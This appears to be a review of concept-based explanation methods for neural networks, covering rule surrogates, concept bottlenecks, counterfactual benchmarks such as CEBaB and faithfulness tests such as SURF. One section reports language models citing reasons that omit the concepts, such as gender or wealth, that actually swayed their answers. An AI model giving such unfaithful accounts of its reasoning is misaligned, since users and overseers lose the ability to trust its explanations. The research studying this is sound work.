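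The artificial cases come from a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution. The algorithm starts with many copies of the original case x, swaps values between them, replaces some values at random and keeps the fittest, for ten generations. The fitness of a case z in the first half is

[z gets the same decision as x] + (1 − distance between z and x) − [z is identical to x],

where a bracket counts as 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. For the second half, the first bracket rewards a different decision instead. The generated cases gather close to x and near the boundary between the two decisions, where a tree has the most to learn.

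Guidotti and colleagues illustrate the next step with a 22-year-old clerk whose income is 800 and whose loan application the model denies. The path that this case follows through the tree supplies the reason:

age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900 → deny

Four other paths lead to "grant". For each one, LORE counts the conditions the applicant doesn't meet, and it keeps the paths with the fewest. Two paths have only one unmet condition each, so the explanation includes both. The clerk would get the loan with an income above 900, or with a different type of job. The other two paths require her to be over 25 and to change something else, so LORE leaves them out. Counting conditions ignores how hard each one is to meet, so a new occupation counts the same as a small raise. Guidotti and colleagues note the same problem with age, which nobody can lower.

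LORE's tree was more reliable at explaining a decision than at predicting what would reverse it. Across three datasets about people, the tree agreed with the model 96% of the time on the case it explained. LORE also turns each alternative path into a concrete new case, such as the same clerk with an income just above 900. On these cases the tree and the model agreed only 59% of the time, so about four in ten of the changes that should have reversed the decision did not. One likely cause is that LORE moves the case only just past the tree's threshold, where a small error in the tree can make its prediction wrong. Other ways of generating the artificial cases did worse, with agreement between 35% and 50%.

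A second problem is that the generated cases are random, so repeated runs can explain the same case differently. Guidotti and colleagues explained the same case ten times and measured how much the features in the ten rules overlapped, where 1 means identical sets. For neural networks that judged credit applications, the overlap was 0.69 with LORE and 0.53 with anchors. Bobek and Nalepa got different explanations in repeated runs too. They also found that some branches of LORE's trees, which they call phantom branches, match generated cases but no real data, so advice based on them may describe a person who couldn't exist.

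### From features to concepts

People can recognise and name features such as age and income, but not pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues explained an image classifier's "beagle" prediction with an anchor made of image patches. When they kept those patches and pasted other pictures over the rest, the classifier confidently predicted "beagle" for a dog under water and a dog with a human body. The rule "if these patches are present, then beagle" is precise, but like a heatmap, it doesn't name what the patches show. Guidotti and colleagues suggested that LORE could handle images if an earlier step turned each image into a table of concepts.

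Elshawi, Sherif and Sakr (2021), in *Towards Automated Concept-based Decision Tree Explanations for CNNs*, built such a method, which they call ACDTE. To explain one photograph, it works as follows:

1. It takes a collection of images, which the user can choose, and finds the 100 whose internal representations in the network lie closest to the photograph's.
2. A separate segmentation network cuts these 100 images into regions. ACDTE runs each region through the network being explained and groups the regions with similar representations. It discards groups that are small or come from very few images. Each remaining group is a concept.
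3. For each concept, it trains a linear classifier to tell the group's regions from an equal number of regions from other groups. This classifier is the concept detector.
4. The detectors turn each of the 100 images into a row of zeros and ones, which record the concepts present in it.
5. ACDTE fits a decision tree that predicts the network's class for each image from its row. The photograph's path through the tree gives the reason, and the alternatives come from other paths, as in LORE.

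Elshawi and colleagues say the second step should remove the lamp group because lamps appear in few bedroom images. But if the network relied on a lamp in the photograph someone wants explained, the tree could not show it.

The example is a photograph that a ResNet50 network classified as "coast". The tree, which has a depth of 4, gives the presence of mountain and sea as the reason. Without the sea, the prediction would be "snowy mountain" if there were trees and "highway" if there were none. "Snowy mountain" is plausible, but "highway" is odd, since nothing about a treeless mountain suggests a highway. It probably reflects which images happened to be among the 100 neighbours, and with a larger set the tree might have included a test for roads.

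Elshawi and colleagues explained the network's predictions for 1,000 photographs from 30 classes. With trees of depth 10, which allow up to ten questions per image, fidelity was 0.87 and the tree's prediction matched the network's on the explained photograph in 91% of cases. They measured fidelity on the same 100 images they had used to fit each tree, and as an F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, instead of a simple share of matches. A tree of that depth can have 1,024 different endings, far more than the number of images it was fitted to, so a high score on those images is easy to get. The 91% is more informative because the explained photographs came from a different collection. But both numbers are for trees much deeper than the coast example, and both fell as the trees became shallower. The shallowest trees tested had a depth of 5, so there is no measurement for a tree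 as readable as that example.

Elshawi and colleagues also removed the ten most tightly clustered concepts and refitted the trees. Accuracy on the training images fell from 92.4% to 75.3%. The concepts evidently carry information about the network's predictions, though they may not cause those predictions.

Thirty people took part in a further test. When they had to choose between a concept's image regions and random ones, 87% picked the concept's regions as more meaningful. They then saw photographs, each with the network's prediction, such as "street", and four concepts, one of them ACDTE's top concept and the other three random. On average, 85% chose ACDTE's concept as the one that contributed most to the prediction. But people know what streets look like, so they could choose correctly without knowing anything about the network. Nobody in the test saw a tree, so the results don't show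 whether people can follow one or learn anything from it.

### Learning the rule together with the network

ACDTE's tree is a surrogate, so it may reach the network's answer for a different reason. Barbiero and colleagues change the network itself so that a short rule can describe it. Their network takes concept scores as input, like the second part of a concept bottleneck model. In its first layer, giving one concept more influence leaves less for the others, and each class has its own copy of this layer.

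The layer first measures the relevance of concept j by adding up the sizes of all the weights that lead out of it, ignoring their signs. If γⱼ is this total, a softmax turns the totals into shares that add up to 1:

αⱼ = e^(γⱼ/τ) / (e^(γ₁/τ) + … + e^(γₖ/τ))

When the number τ, called the temperature, is high, all concepts get nearly equal shares, and when it is low, the strongest concept gets almost everything. The layer then divides every share by the largest one, so that the strongest concept has a value of 1, and multiplies each concept's score by the resulting value. The table shows invented numbers for the class "bedroom" at a temperature of 1.

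| Concept | Total weight | Share | Share divided by the largest | Appears in rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 3.0 | 0.44 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Sink | 2.8 | 0.36 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Lamp | 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.37 | No |
| Sky | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 | No |

The training objective adds a penalty on the entropy of the shares:

(classification loss) + λ · H, where H = −(α₁ log α₁ + … + αₖ log αₖ), added up over all classes

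H is zero when one concept has the whole share and largest when all the shares are equal, so training favours networks that use few concepts per class. Barbiero and colleagues also tried penalising the total weights directly, but that left concepts unrelated to the class with too much influence.

After training, they extract the rules from a truth table with one row per image. They keep the concepts whose value in the fourth column is at least 0.5, round each image's scores for these concepts to 0 or 1, and record whether the network assigned the image to the class. If the network classifies a photograph with a bed score of 0.9 and a sink score of 0.1 as a bedroom, the photograph gives the row "bed 1, sink 0, bedroom 1" and the rule "bed and no sink". Joining the rules of many examples with "or" gives a rule for the whole class. Standard methods can shorten this rule, for instance from "(person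 and nose) or (no person and nose)" to "nose". In their tests, these rules were far more concise than those of decision trees and rule lists.

The rule for one example includes every concept that passes the threshold, even if the concept isn't needed for the prediction. If the lamp had also passed, the rule for a bedroom with a lamp and no sink would be "bed and lamp and no sink", although "bed and no sink" is enough.

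The rule can also leave out something the network uses. In the table, the lamp's value of 0.37 keeps it out of the rule, but a lamp score of 0.6 still enters the network as 0.22. A lamp can then decide a close case without appearing in the explanation. The entropy penalty shrinks these contributions but may not eliminate them, so the rules need to be checked against the network. The rules gave the same answer as the network more than 99% of the time on two of the four tasks, handwritten digits and birds, and 79% of the time when predicting whether patients would survive intensive care.

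### A new rule for every input

One fixed set of rules may be too crude when concept scores lose part of what the network has detected. Some models therefore represent each concept with both a score and an embedding, a list of numbers that can hold more detail than the score. Embeddings make predictions more accurate, but people can't interpret the individual numbers. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Deep Concept Reasoner, which is designed to combine the accuracy of embeddings with the readability of scores. It uses neural networks to build a rule for each input from the embeddings, then computes its answer by applying that rule to the scores alone.

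For each class, two small networks determine which concepts appear in the rule and how. One sets each concept's role, which is 1 if the concept should be present and 0 if it should be absent. The other sets its relevance, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Barbiero and colleagues use the example of the class "banana" with the concepts soft, round and yellow. Soft gets a relevance of 0 because bananas can be soft or hard. Round and yellow both get a relevance of 1, but round has a role of 0 and yellow a role of 1, so the rule is "yellow and not round".

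To apply the rule, the model uses fuzzy logic, which extends "and", "or" and "not" to numbers between 0 and 1. In the version that Barbiero and colleagues chose, "and" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts from 1. When every role is 0 or 1, the score for the class is

the smallest value, over all concepts, of max(1 − relevance, match),

where the match is the concept score if the role is 1, and 1 minus the score if the role is 0. Suppose a fruit scores 1 for soft, 0.2 for round and 0.9 for yellow. Soft has no relevance, so its value is 1 and can't lower the result. Round gives 0.8 and yellow 0.9. The score for "banana" is therefore 0.8, and the concept that limits it is roundness. In practice roles and relevances can also take values in between, which makes the rule harder to read. The concepts compete for relevance, as in the entropy-based layer, and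 the user can adjust the competition to get shorter rules.

The model found the correct rules on tasks where they were already known. One task was to add two handwritten digits, without labels for the individual digits. One rule it learned was that the sum is 17 if the first digit is 9 and the second is 8, or the other way round. It was 97.4% accurate, while four systems given the rules of addition in advance scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. Small changes to an input also changed the model's rules less than they changed LIME's explanations of another model.

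An obvious objection is that an opaque network generates the rule. Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for the concept "bed". If the network generates the rule "bed", the score for "bedroom" is 0.9, and if it generates "no bed", the score is 0.1. Since the network can produce either answer from the same concept score, the real decision may lie in its choice of rule, which is left unexplained. ConceptDistil has the same weakness because its weights can change freely.

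Some of the model's successes make this worry more serious. Barbiero and colleagues trained it on one set of facial attributes and tested it on a partly different set, such as one with moustaches instead of beards. Simpler models that saw only the scores did little better than chance, but their model still worked well. They attribute its performance to extra information in the embeddings. That information could affect the answer only by shaping the rule, and someone reading the rule doesn't see it.

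For example, in a test with three concepts, the correct answer was class 1 when all three were present and class 0 when none were. The model wrongly detected the second and third concepts in an example of class 0, then produced the rule "not the first, and the second, and the third → class 1". Barbiero and colleagues present this as a useful explanation of the error because it lets a user see that the concept scores were wrong. It does, but the task contains no such rule. The rule repeats the scores the model had just computed and attaches a class to them.

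They acknowledge that the model's overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable. One can join the rules it generated for the training data with "or", but the result only approximates its behaviour on new inputs.

### Keeping the answer tied to the rule

*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) adapts the Deep Concept Reasoner to restaurant reviews, with concepts such as food, service and noise. A separate classifier, which also reads the language model's representation of the review, makes the final prediction instead of the rule. This brings back the central problem of surrogates, because the reader gets a rule that didn't produce the prediction. With BERT as the language model, the classifier was right 69.3% of the time and the rule layer 65.4%. Yang concludes that the concepts can't fully explain some of the answers.

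Yang also trained a version without concept labels. Concept accuracy fell from 86% to 26%, which is worse than guessing among the three possible values (positive, negative and unknown), but the rule layer's accuracy rose slightly, from 65.4% to 67.3%. The layer's accuracy evidently didn't depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggested. One reason may be that Yang's formula for the layer's output contains the roles and relevances but not the concept scores, so the network that produces the rule can determine the answer alone.

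A stricter reply to the objection is to have the network select rules instead of writing them. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which Debot and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a limited set of rules during training and stores them. For each input, a neural network selects one stored rule, and the model applies it to the concept scores. People can read the whole set before anyone uses the model and check, for example, that no rule allows a bedroom without a bed. In the test with three concepts, if the store had held only the two correct rules, neither would have fit the mistaken scores. Both classes would then have scored low, which would have been a warning to the user.

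How the network selects a rule is still opaque. Suppose the store for "bedroom" contains "bed and no sink" and "bed and lamp", and a photograph shows a bed but no sink and no lamp. The first rule gives "bedroom" and the second doesn't, so the answer depends on which rule the network selects. If the store contained both "bed" and "no bed", the network could again produce either answer for any photograph. A stored set limits the reasons a model can give, and how much that helps depends on which rules are in it.

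## Testing a concept by changing it in the input

A rule such as "bed and no sink" doesn't show whether the network would still answer "bedroom" if the bed were missing from the photograph. The most direct test is to remove the bed and run the network again. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) instead deletes concepts inside the network, but changing the input works even without access to the network's internals. It requires a second photograph that differs from the first only in the bed, and producing that photograph is most of the work.

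Comparing existing photographs is a poor substitute for editing them. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) imagine a collection in which bicycles and cars usually appear together, and a network that has learned to recognise bicycles without using the cars. The network outputs "bicycle" far more often for photographs with a car, so a method based on such associations will identify the car as a reason, even though editing the cars out would barely change the output.

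They tested this with images of a single red or green bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network still learned to ignore colour, and recolouring a bar did not change the prediction. TCAV nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible, probably because colour and class were strongly correlated. When the shares were 99% and 1%, the network did rely on colour, and TCAV again gave a score of 1.0.

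### Average and individual effects

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average difference that a concept makes to the output:

E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E stands for the average over inputs. The expression do(C = 1) means that the experimenter makes the concept present in every input, rather than selecting the inputs that already contain it. In one version of the bar experiment, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The average output for "horizontal" was 0.21 higher for red bars than for green ones, but only because more of the red bars were horizontal; recolouring the bars had an effect of 0.00.

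To explain a single prediction, one needs the effect on a single input. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, call this the individual causal concept effect and estimate it as

f(x with one concept changed) − f(x).

Suppose a classifier sorts restaurant reviews into negative, neutral and positive. The original review is "The soup was wonderful, but the waiter ignored us", and the edited version is "The soup was wonderful, and the waiter looked after us". The numbers in the table are invented.

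| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the original review | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Output with good service | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Individual effect of the change | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Effect estimated by an explanation method | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Good service raises the probability of "positive" by 0.5 here. In a review that also complains about cold soup and a filthy room, the same change might raise it by only 0.02. The average effect over the two reviews is 0.26, which is far from the effect in either one.

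The last two rows show how to score an explanation method. The straight-line distance between the estimated and measured effects is 0.28. The cosine distance, which compares only their directions, is 0.01, so the method is almost exactly right about which classes gain and lose. But it underestimates the size of the effect, giving 0.37 instead of 0.65.

### Rewritten restaurant reviews

Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB benchmark to make this comparison on real text. They took 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid people to rewrite them with one change, such as making the service good or removing any mention of the food, while keeping everything else the same. The four concepts were food, service, ambiance and noise, each of which could be positive, negative or unknown. The originals and rewrites total 15,089 texts. Five people labelled each text for every concept and rated it from one to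 five stars.

The rewrites also show how a classifier's ratings compare with people's. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating predicted by a classifier based on the language model BERT by an average of 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star increase in people's ratings. Changing the service raised the predicted rating by 1.42 stars, but people's ratings by only 0.98. An explanation of this classifier should report the 1.42-star effect of service, even though the effect on people's ratings was smaller.

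A simple baseline did best overall. It finds another real review with the concept labels the rewritten review should have, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for the other review. TCAV, ConceptSHAP and most of the other methods did worse. INLP, which removes a concept from the network's internal representation, tied with the baseline on the direction of the effects but not on their size.

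The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline received the desired change and the predicted labels of all four concepts, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP received neither. A method that gives "service" the same number whether the service becomes good or goes unmentioned can't predict both effects correctly. But someone who wants to know how better service would have changed the rating needs that prediction.

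### Replacing the human editor

Few datasets come with thousands of human rewrites. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses them only to train a surrogate model. The surrogate reads the original review and a code for a change, such as "service becomes positive", and learns to predict the classifier's output for the rewritten review. It can then explain the classifier's predictions for new reviews without any rewriting. For the BERT classifier, its straight-line error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. Training on pairs of real reviews whose labels differed in one concept, instead of human rewrites, gave an error of 0.63.

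This partly answers the objection that a surrogate may reach the network's outputs for different reasons. If the training examples included photographs with only the beds removed, a surrogate that relied on beds instead of pillows would make mistakes on them. But adding human rewrites to the training data of a simpler surrogate, which predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels, reduced its error only from 0.74 to 0.73.

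A language model can also write the changed review. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT which concept to change and which related concepts to hold fixed. Its rewrites gave an average error of 0.30 across five classifiers and three distance measures, compared with 0.58 for the baseline that had performed best on CEBaB. A much smaller model trained on human rewrites reached 0.28.

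Rewriting takes time and money, so Gat and colleagues also improved matching, the search for similar real reviews. They trained a model to place each review close to rewrites that changed only the intended concept and far from rewrites that changed a different concept. Searching with this model is up to a thousand times faster than rewriting, but its error was 0.52. When they added the human rewrites to the pool of candidates, the error fell to 0.09. Evidently the model was good at finding a suitable text when the pool contained one, but the pool of real reviews seldom did.

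### Generated images and time series

Goyal and colleagues change a concept in a photograph with a variational autoencoder that takes the image and the concept's label. They have it redraw the photograph with the label reversed. In one example, they tested a classifier trained on photographs in which glasses were far more common among women than among men. The classifier gave a photograph of a person in glasses a 0.88 probability of showing a woman, and gave the redrawn image without glasses a probability of 0.40, so the glasses had an effect of 0.48.

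Redrawing can distort such results. In the bar experiment where the network relied on colour, the true average effect was 0.58. Comparing pairs of generated images gave 0.59, but comparing each original with its redrawn version gave only 0.30. For photographs of bathrooms and showers, the true effect of an added object was 0.69, and the two estimates were 0.65 and 0.35. The two comparisons agreed closely on coloured digits. An explanation of a particular photograph has to start from the original, so it depends on the less accurate comparison.

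*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen et al., 2025) uses StarGAN, a network that alters chosen attributes of a face, to explain why a classifier labelled a man and a woman "young". Adding glasses changed neither prediction. Grey hair was enough to make the classifier call the man old, but not the woman.

For time series, such as heart recordings or energy demand, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, train a sparse autoencoder on the series itself rather than on a network's activations. Changing one concept score and decoding the result gives a new series to run through the black box. The training objective is

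(reconstruction and sparsity losses) + (prediction loss) + α · (consistency loss) + λ · (counterfactual loss).

The prediction loss keeps the black box's output for the redrawn series close to its output for the original. Under the consistency loss, when the decoder turns a new combination of concept scores into a series, the encoder should recover the same scores. The counterfactual loss encourages changes to the same concept to affect the black box in similar ways, and changes to different concepts to affect it differently.

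To test the explanations, Oublal and colleagues removed the concepts that TimeSAE considered relevant and measured the squared change in the black box's output. TimeSAE produced the largest change on three of five datasets and the second largest on the other two. On a synthetic dataset, the score was 2.12 with the full objective, 1.91 without the counterfactual loss and 1.31 without the prediction loss.

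Any large change in the output counts in a concept's favour on this test, even if it occurs because the decoder produced an unrealistic series. The concepts also start without names, and Oublal and colleagues later use labelled examples to link them to named ones.

### Checking the reasons a language model gives

When a language model explains its answer in words, it usually mentions concepts. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts a model mentions with the ones that affect its answers. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept their ages and skills the same, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

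To apply the test more widely, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions of the question with each concept changed or removed. The model under test answers every version 50 times. The researchers measure a concept's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers to the changed and original questions, averaged over the changes. They also measure how often the model's explanations present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures across the concepts in a question, and ranges from −1 to 1. Because each question has few concepts, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

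One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. It mentioned those actions in every explanation, though their effect on its answers was only 0.03, and never mentioned the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the wealth was removed from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help with the measurements. Matton and colleagues suggest that it had learned in safety training not to judge people when a question mentioned their social status.

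A model can score high even when its explanations rarely mention an important concept. On the same question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 because its explanations always mentioned the men's actions, which had the largest effect (0.37). But only 2% of its explanations mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

The average scores on questions about social bias were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On medical exam questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. Each average comes from 30 questions and has a wide margin of error, so the ranking is uncertain. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

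### When more than one concept changes

All these tests can go wrong if an edit also changes something other than the intended concept. A generator trained on photographs of streets may also add a car when asked for a bicycle, and the measured effect of the bicycle would then include the effect of the car. Some pairs of concepts can't change separately, because one excludes the other.

CEBaB uses labels to check its rewrites. For 99% of them, most of the five labellers agreed that the intended concept had the intended value, and the benchmark compares only texts whose labels differ in a single concept. But the labels cover just four concepts, so a rewrite could still change the tone or length of a review. Gat and colleagues automated a similar check when preparing training data for their matching model. They trained a classifier for each concept and discarded rewrites in which another concept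 seemed to have changed.

Goyal and colleagues test the image generator with two concepts whose effects they can predict. Changing the digit itself should have a large effect on a classifier of handwritten digits, and the measured effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of about 0.2. A label assigned at random should have no effect, and its measured effect was 0.003. They note that a generator can pass both tests and still give wrong estimates for other concepts.

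An edit can also change too little. If a photograph contains both a bed and pillows, and either is enough for the network to predict "bedroom", removing one at a time will make both seem irrelevant. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several together.

Changing one concept should sometimes change others too. For example, making a person in a photograph older would probably also make their hair greyer. Bjøru and colleagues use a causal graph to decide which other concepts should change. Suppose ageing a particular person would turn their hair grey with probability 0.6, and the classifier predicts "old" only if the hair is grey. The explanation is then that making the person older would have changed the prediction with probability 0.6. This number depends on the graph as well as the classifier, and in their example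 the directions of the graph's arrows came from a language model.

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark in which the effects of changing a concept are known. Equations determine the values of at least eight concepts, and GPT-4o writes a text from those values, such as a job applicant's personal statement. To change one concept, the researchers recalculate the concepts that depend on it and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and outline. The table gives the average error of several methods on both benchmarks. The two columns cover different classifiers, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

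| Source of the changed text | CEBaB | LIBERTy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by a language model | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Real text with matching concept labels | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Most similar text, according to a model trained on the classifier's task | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Random text with the new value of the concept | 0.66 | – |

Language-model rewrites did best on CEBaB and worst of these methods on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues think this is because a language model can imitate the way people edit a short review, whereas matching finds texts produced by the same process as the originals. Matching may have done better partly because the matching model was similar to the classifier. For a classifier trained on the same task, the error was 0.16 with matching and 0.50 with rewriting. For GPT-4o, which had no such training, the errors were 0.48 and 0.58.

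The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In LIBERTy's equations for job applications, gender influences education and work experience. A hiring model that used only education could therefore show an effect of gender, even if it gave the same score to two applications that differed only in the applicant's gender.

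## Does the explanation match what the network computes?

Measuring a concept's individual causal effect requires a second input that differs only in that concept, which is hard to produce. So researchers who propose a new concept method more often test it inside the network, where removing a concept takes one line of arithmetic. One kind of test removes or restores concepts in order of importance and tracks how the output changes. The other uses a surrogate model to compute the output from the explanation and compares the result with the network's.

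### Removing and restoring concepts

In the bedroom example, the contributions rank the bed first, the lamp second and the sink last, and the logit is 1.6. Removing the bed lowers the logit to −1.1, and removing the lamp as well lowers it to −1.7. Removing the sink then raises it to −1.5, which is the constant. An explanation that wrongly ranked the lamp first would produce the sequence 1.6, 1.0, −1.7, −1.5. The largest drop would come at the second removal instead of the first, so this explanation would do worse on the deletion test.

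The insertion test runs in the other direction, starting with every score at 0 and a logit of −1.5. Restoring the bed first raises the logit to 1.2, whereas restoring the lamp first raises it only to −0.9.

Bhusal and colleagues ran both tests on many images and tracked accuracy instead of the logit. On ImageNet, the insertion scores were 0.91 for ICE, 0.93 for CRAFT and 0.97 for FACE, much closer together than the deletion scores reported earlier. A few good concepts are probably enough to restore the right class, even when removing them would leave others that also support it.

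Both tests use only the order of the concepts. An explanation that gave the bed a contribution of 100 and the lamp 99 would do as well as one that gave the correct 2.7 and 0.6.

### Activations the network never meets

Kumar and Ahuja think deletion tests are too unreliable to use. One of their objections is that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. ACE paints the relevant pixels grey, CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero, and another method, CDISCO, sets some of the network's weights to zero. Each of these may leave part of the concept behind or damage other concepts, and a grey patch also adds a grey object to the image.

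The other objection is that deletion can push the network into states that real inputs never produce. Suppose every bed in the training photographs had pillows on it. Deleting "bed" and keeping "pillows" creates an activation unlike any from training, so training never determined how the later layers should respond to it. The output may then drop sharply because the activation is unusual, even if the bed itself mattered little. Kumar and Ahuja cite earlier work in which researchers hid a model's dependence on features it used for real inputs by changing how it behaved on unrealistic ones.

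This second objection is weaker at the last layer, where CRAFT and FACE usually run their tests. That layer computes the same weighted sum for every activation, realistic or not, so deleting a concept changes the logit by exactly that concept's contribution. The objection applies fully to earlier layers and to edited pixels.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several attempts to fix the problem that inputs with content removed are unfamiliar to the network. ROAR retrains the network on such inputs, but the result is a different network, which may have learned to use other cues. ROAD instead fills in the missing region, because the shape of the hole can reveal the class, as when a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird.

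An easier precaution is to add controls. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) repeats the deletion test with different replacement values and with random and reversed deletion orders. Shi and colleagues compare removing the top-ranked concepts with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also support the prediction. If both removals damage the prediction about equally, the user learns nothing from the ranking.

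How much a concept appears to affect a network's output depends a good deal on the test used. Li and colleagues compared six measures of this effect in a small language model. The measures differed in whether the concept was changed slightly or removed, and in which aspect of the output was recorded. The average agreement between measures was about 0.5 on Kendall's τ, so two measures put a pair of concepts in the same order about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance.

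### Computing the output from the explanation

A surrogate test does not change the network. The surrogate tests introduced with ICE and ConceptSHAP rebuild the activation from the concept scores and pass the result through the network's last layer. ConceptSHAP's test uses a small extra network to rebuild the activation.

Kumar and Ahuja argue that these surrogates perform calculations that no reader could do. Someone who sees five concepts and their importances can perhaps add up the importances, but can't rebuild an activation with thousands of entries and multiply it by the last layer's weights. If the output follows from the explanation only after such a calculation, the reader still doesn't know how the network produced it. The two tests also ignore the importances, although the reader sees them, and check only one class.

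Their replacement, called SURF, computes the logit for class i as

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁ · s₁ + αᵢ₂ · s₂ + … + αᵢₖ · sₖ,

where each s is the image's score for one of the class's concepts and each α is the importance that the explanation gives to that concept. This is the sum from the bedroom example, with the network's own constant added at the end. Nothing in it needs training.

SURF then measures two errors. The logit error is the average absolute difference between ŷᵢ and the network's logit, over all classes and images. The probability error is

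½ · (|p₁ − p̂₁| + |p₂ − p̂₂| + … ),

averaged over images, where p is the network's probability for a class and p̂ is the surrogate's. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that the surrogate has put in the wrong place. Suppose the network gives "bedroom" 0.60, "hotel room" 0.30 and "office" 0.10, and the surrogate gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Both choose "bedroom", so a test that compares only the top class finds nothing wrong. The probability error is 0.30, mostly because the surrogate has nearly eliminated the hotel room.

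Kumar and Ahuja use both logit and probability errors because a logit error of 2, for example, is hard to interpret when logits vary in size from one network to another. Probability errors are easier to interpret, but they can miss wrong logits for unlikely classes, whose probabilities are near zero either way.

### A check with random importances

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested faithfulness measures on artificial ones. They started with a perfect explanation copied from the network's last layer. Each class had one concept, whose direction and importance together reproduced the class's weights. They then randomized the importances, and finally the directions too. A sound measure should give worse scores at each step. The table shows how often the surrogate chose the network's top class, followed by the probability error.

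| Explanation | ICE's test | ConceptSHAP's test | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% / 0 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 100% / 0 |
| Random importances | 100% / 0 | 9.0% / 0.865 | 97.5% / 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 3.3% / 0.882 | 97.6% / 0.125 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

ICE's test never uses the importances, so it still gave a perfect score after they had become meaningless. That score is defensible if the test was only meant to judge the concepts, which were still perfect at that step, but a good score doesn't show that the whole explanation is accurate.

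ConceptSHAP's test rated the completely random explanation far above the perfect one. The test trains an extra network with about a million adjustable parameters, which is probably enough to recover the class from random measurements of the activation. The perfect explanation's low rating is more surprising, since its concept scores contain everything needed to compute the logits. The extra network may not have trained properly.

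SURF passes the check, but the check favors it because the perfect explanation has exactly the form of SURF's surrogate, which guaranteed an error of zero. SURF's probability error is also nearly the same for the two random explanations (0.862 and 0.883), so it barely reflects the quality of the directions once the importances are wrong.

### Results on Caltech-101

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to published methods, using a ResNet-50 trained to classify Caltech-101 photographs into 101 classes. Each method could use five concepts per class. MCD represents a concept by several directions together, while the other methods use one. The last row repeats the results for the completely random explanation from the check, which used the same network but only one concept per class.

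| Method | Top class matched | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.37 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.15 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.09 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.07 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.01 |
| Random | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 | 0.00 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. CRAFT's errors are about as large as those of random concepts, even though it picks the right class nine times out of ten. This can happen if the surrogate's output is nearly flat. Suppose the network gives "piano" a probability of 0.89, and the surrogate gives all 101 classes about 0.01, with "piano" slightly higher than the rest. The surrogate then picks the same class as the network, but its probability for "piano" is off by 0.88.

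Flatness doesn't seem to be the only problem. For ICE and CRAFT, the rank correlation between the network's and the surrogate's orderings of all the classes is close to zero, so below the top class the surrogate's ranking has almost nothing to do with the network's. Multiplying all the surrogate's logits by a large number would fix the flatness, but it wouldn't change the ranking.

The sparse autoencoder did best here, but its lead is less clear on other networks. On VGG11, an older network, Kumar and Ahuja found that it had the smallest errors of any method but matched the network's top class only 62% of the time, compared with 94% for ICE. On a task of estimating people's ages from photographs, its surrogate's estimates differed from the network's by 3.7 years on average, while the network's differed from the true ages by 5.1 years.

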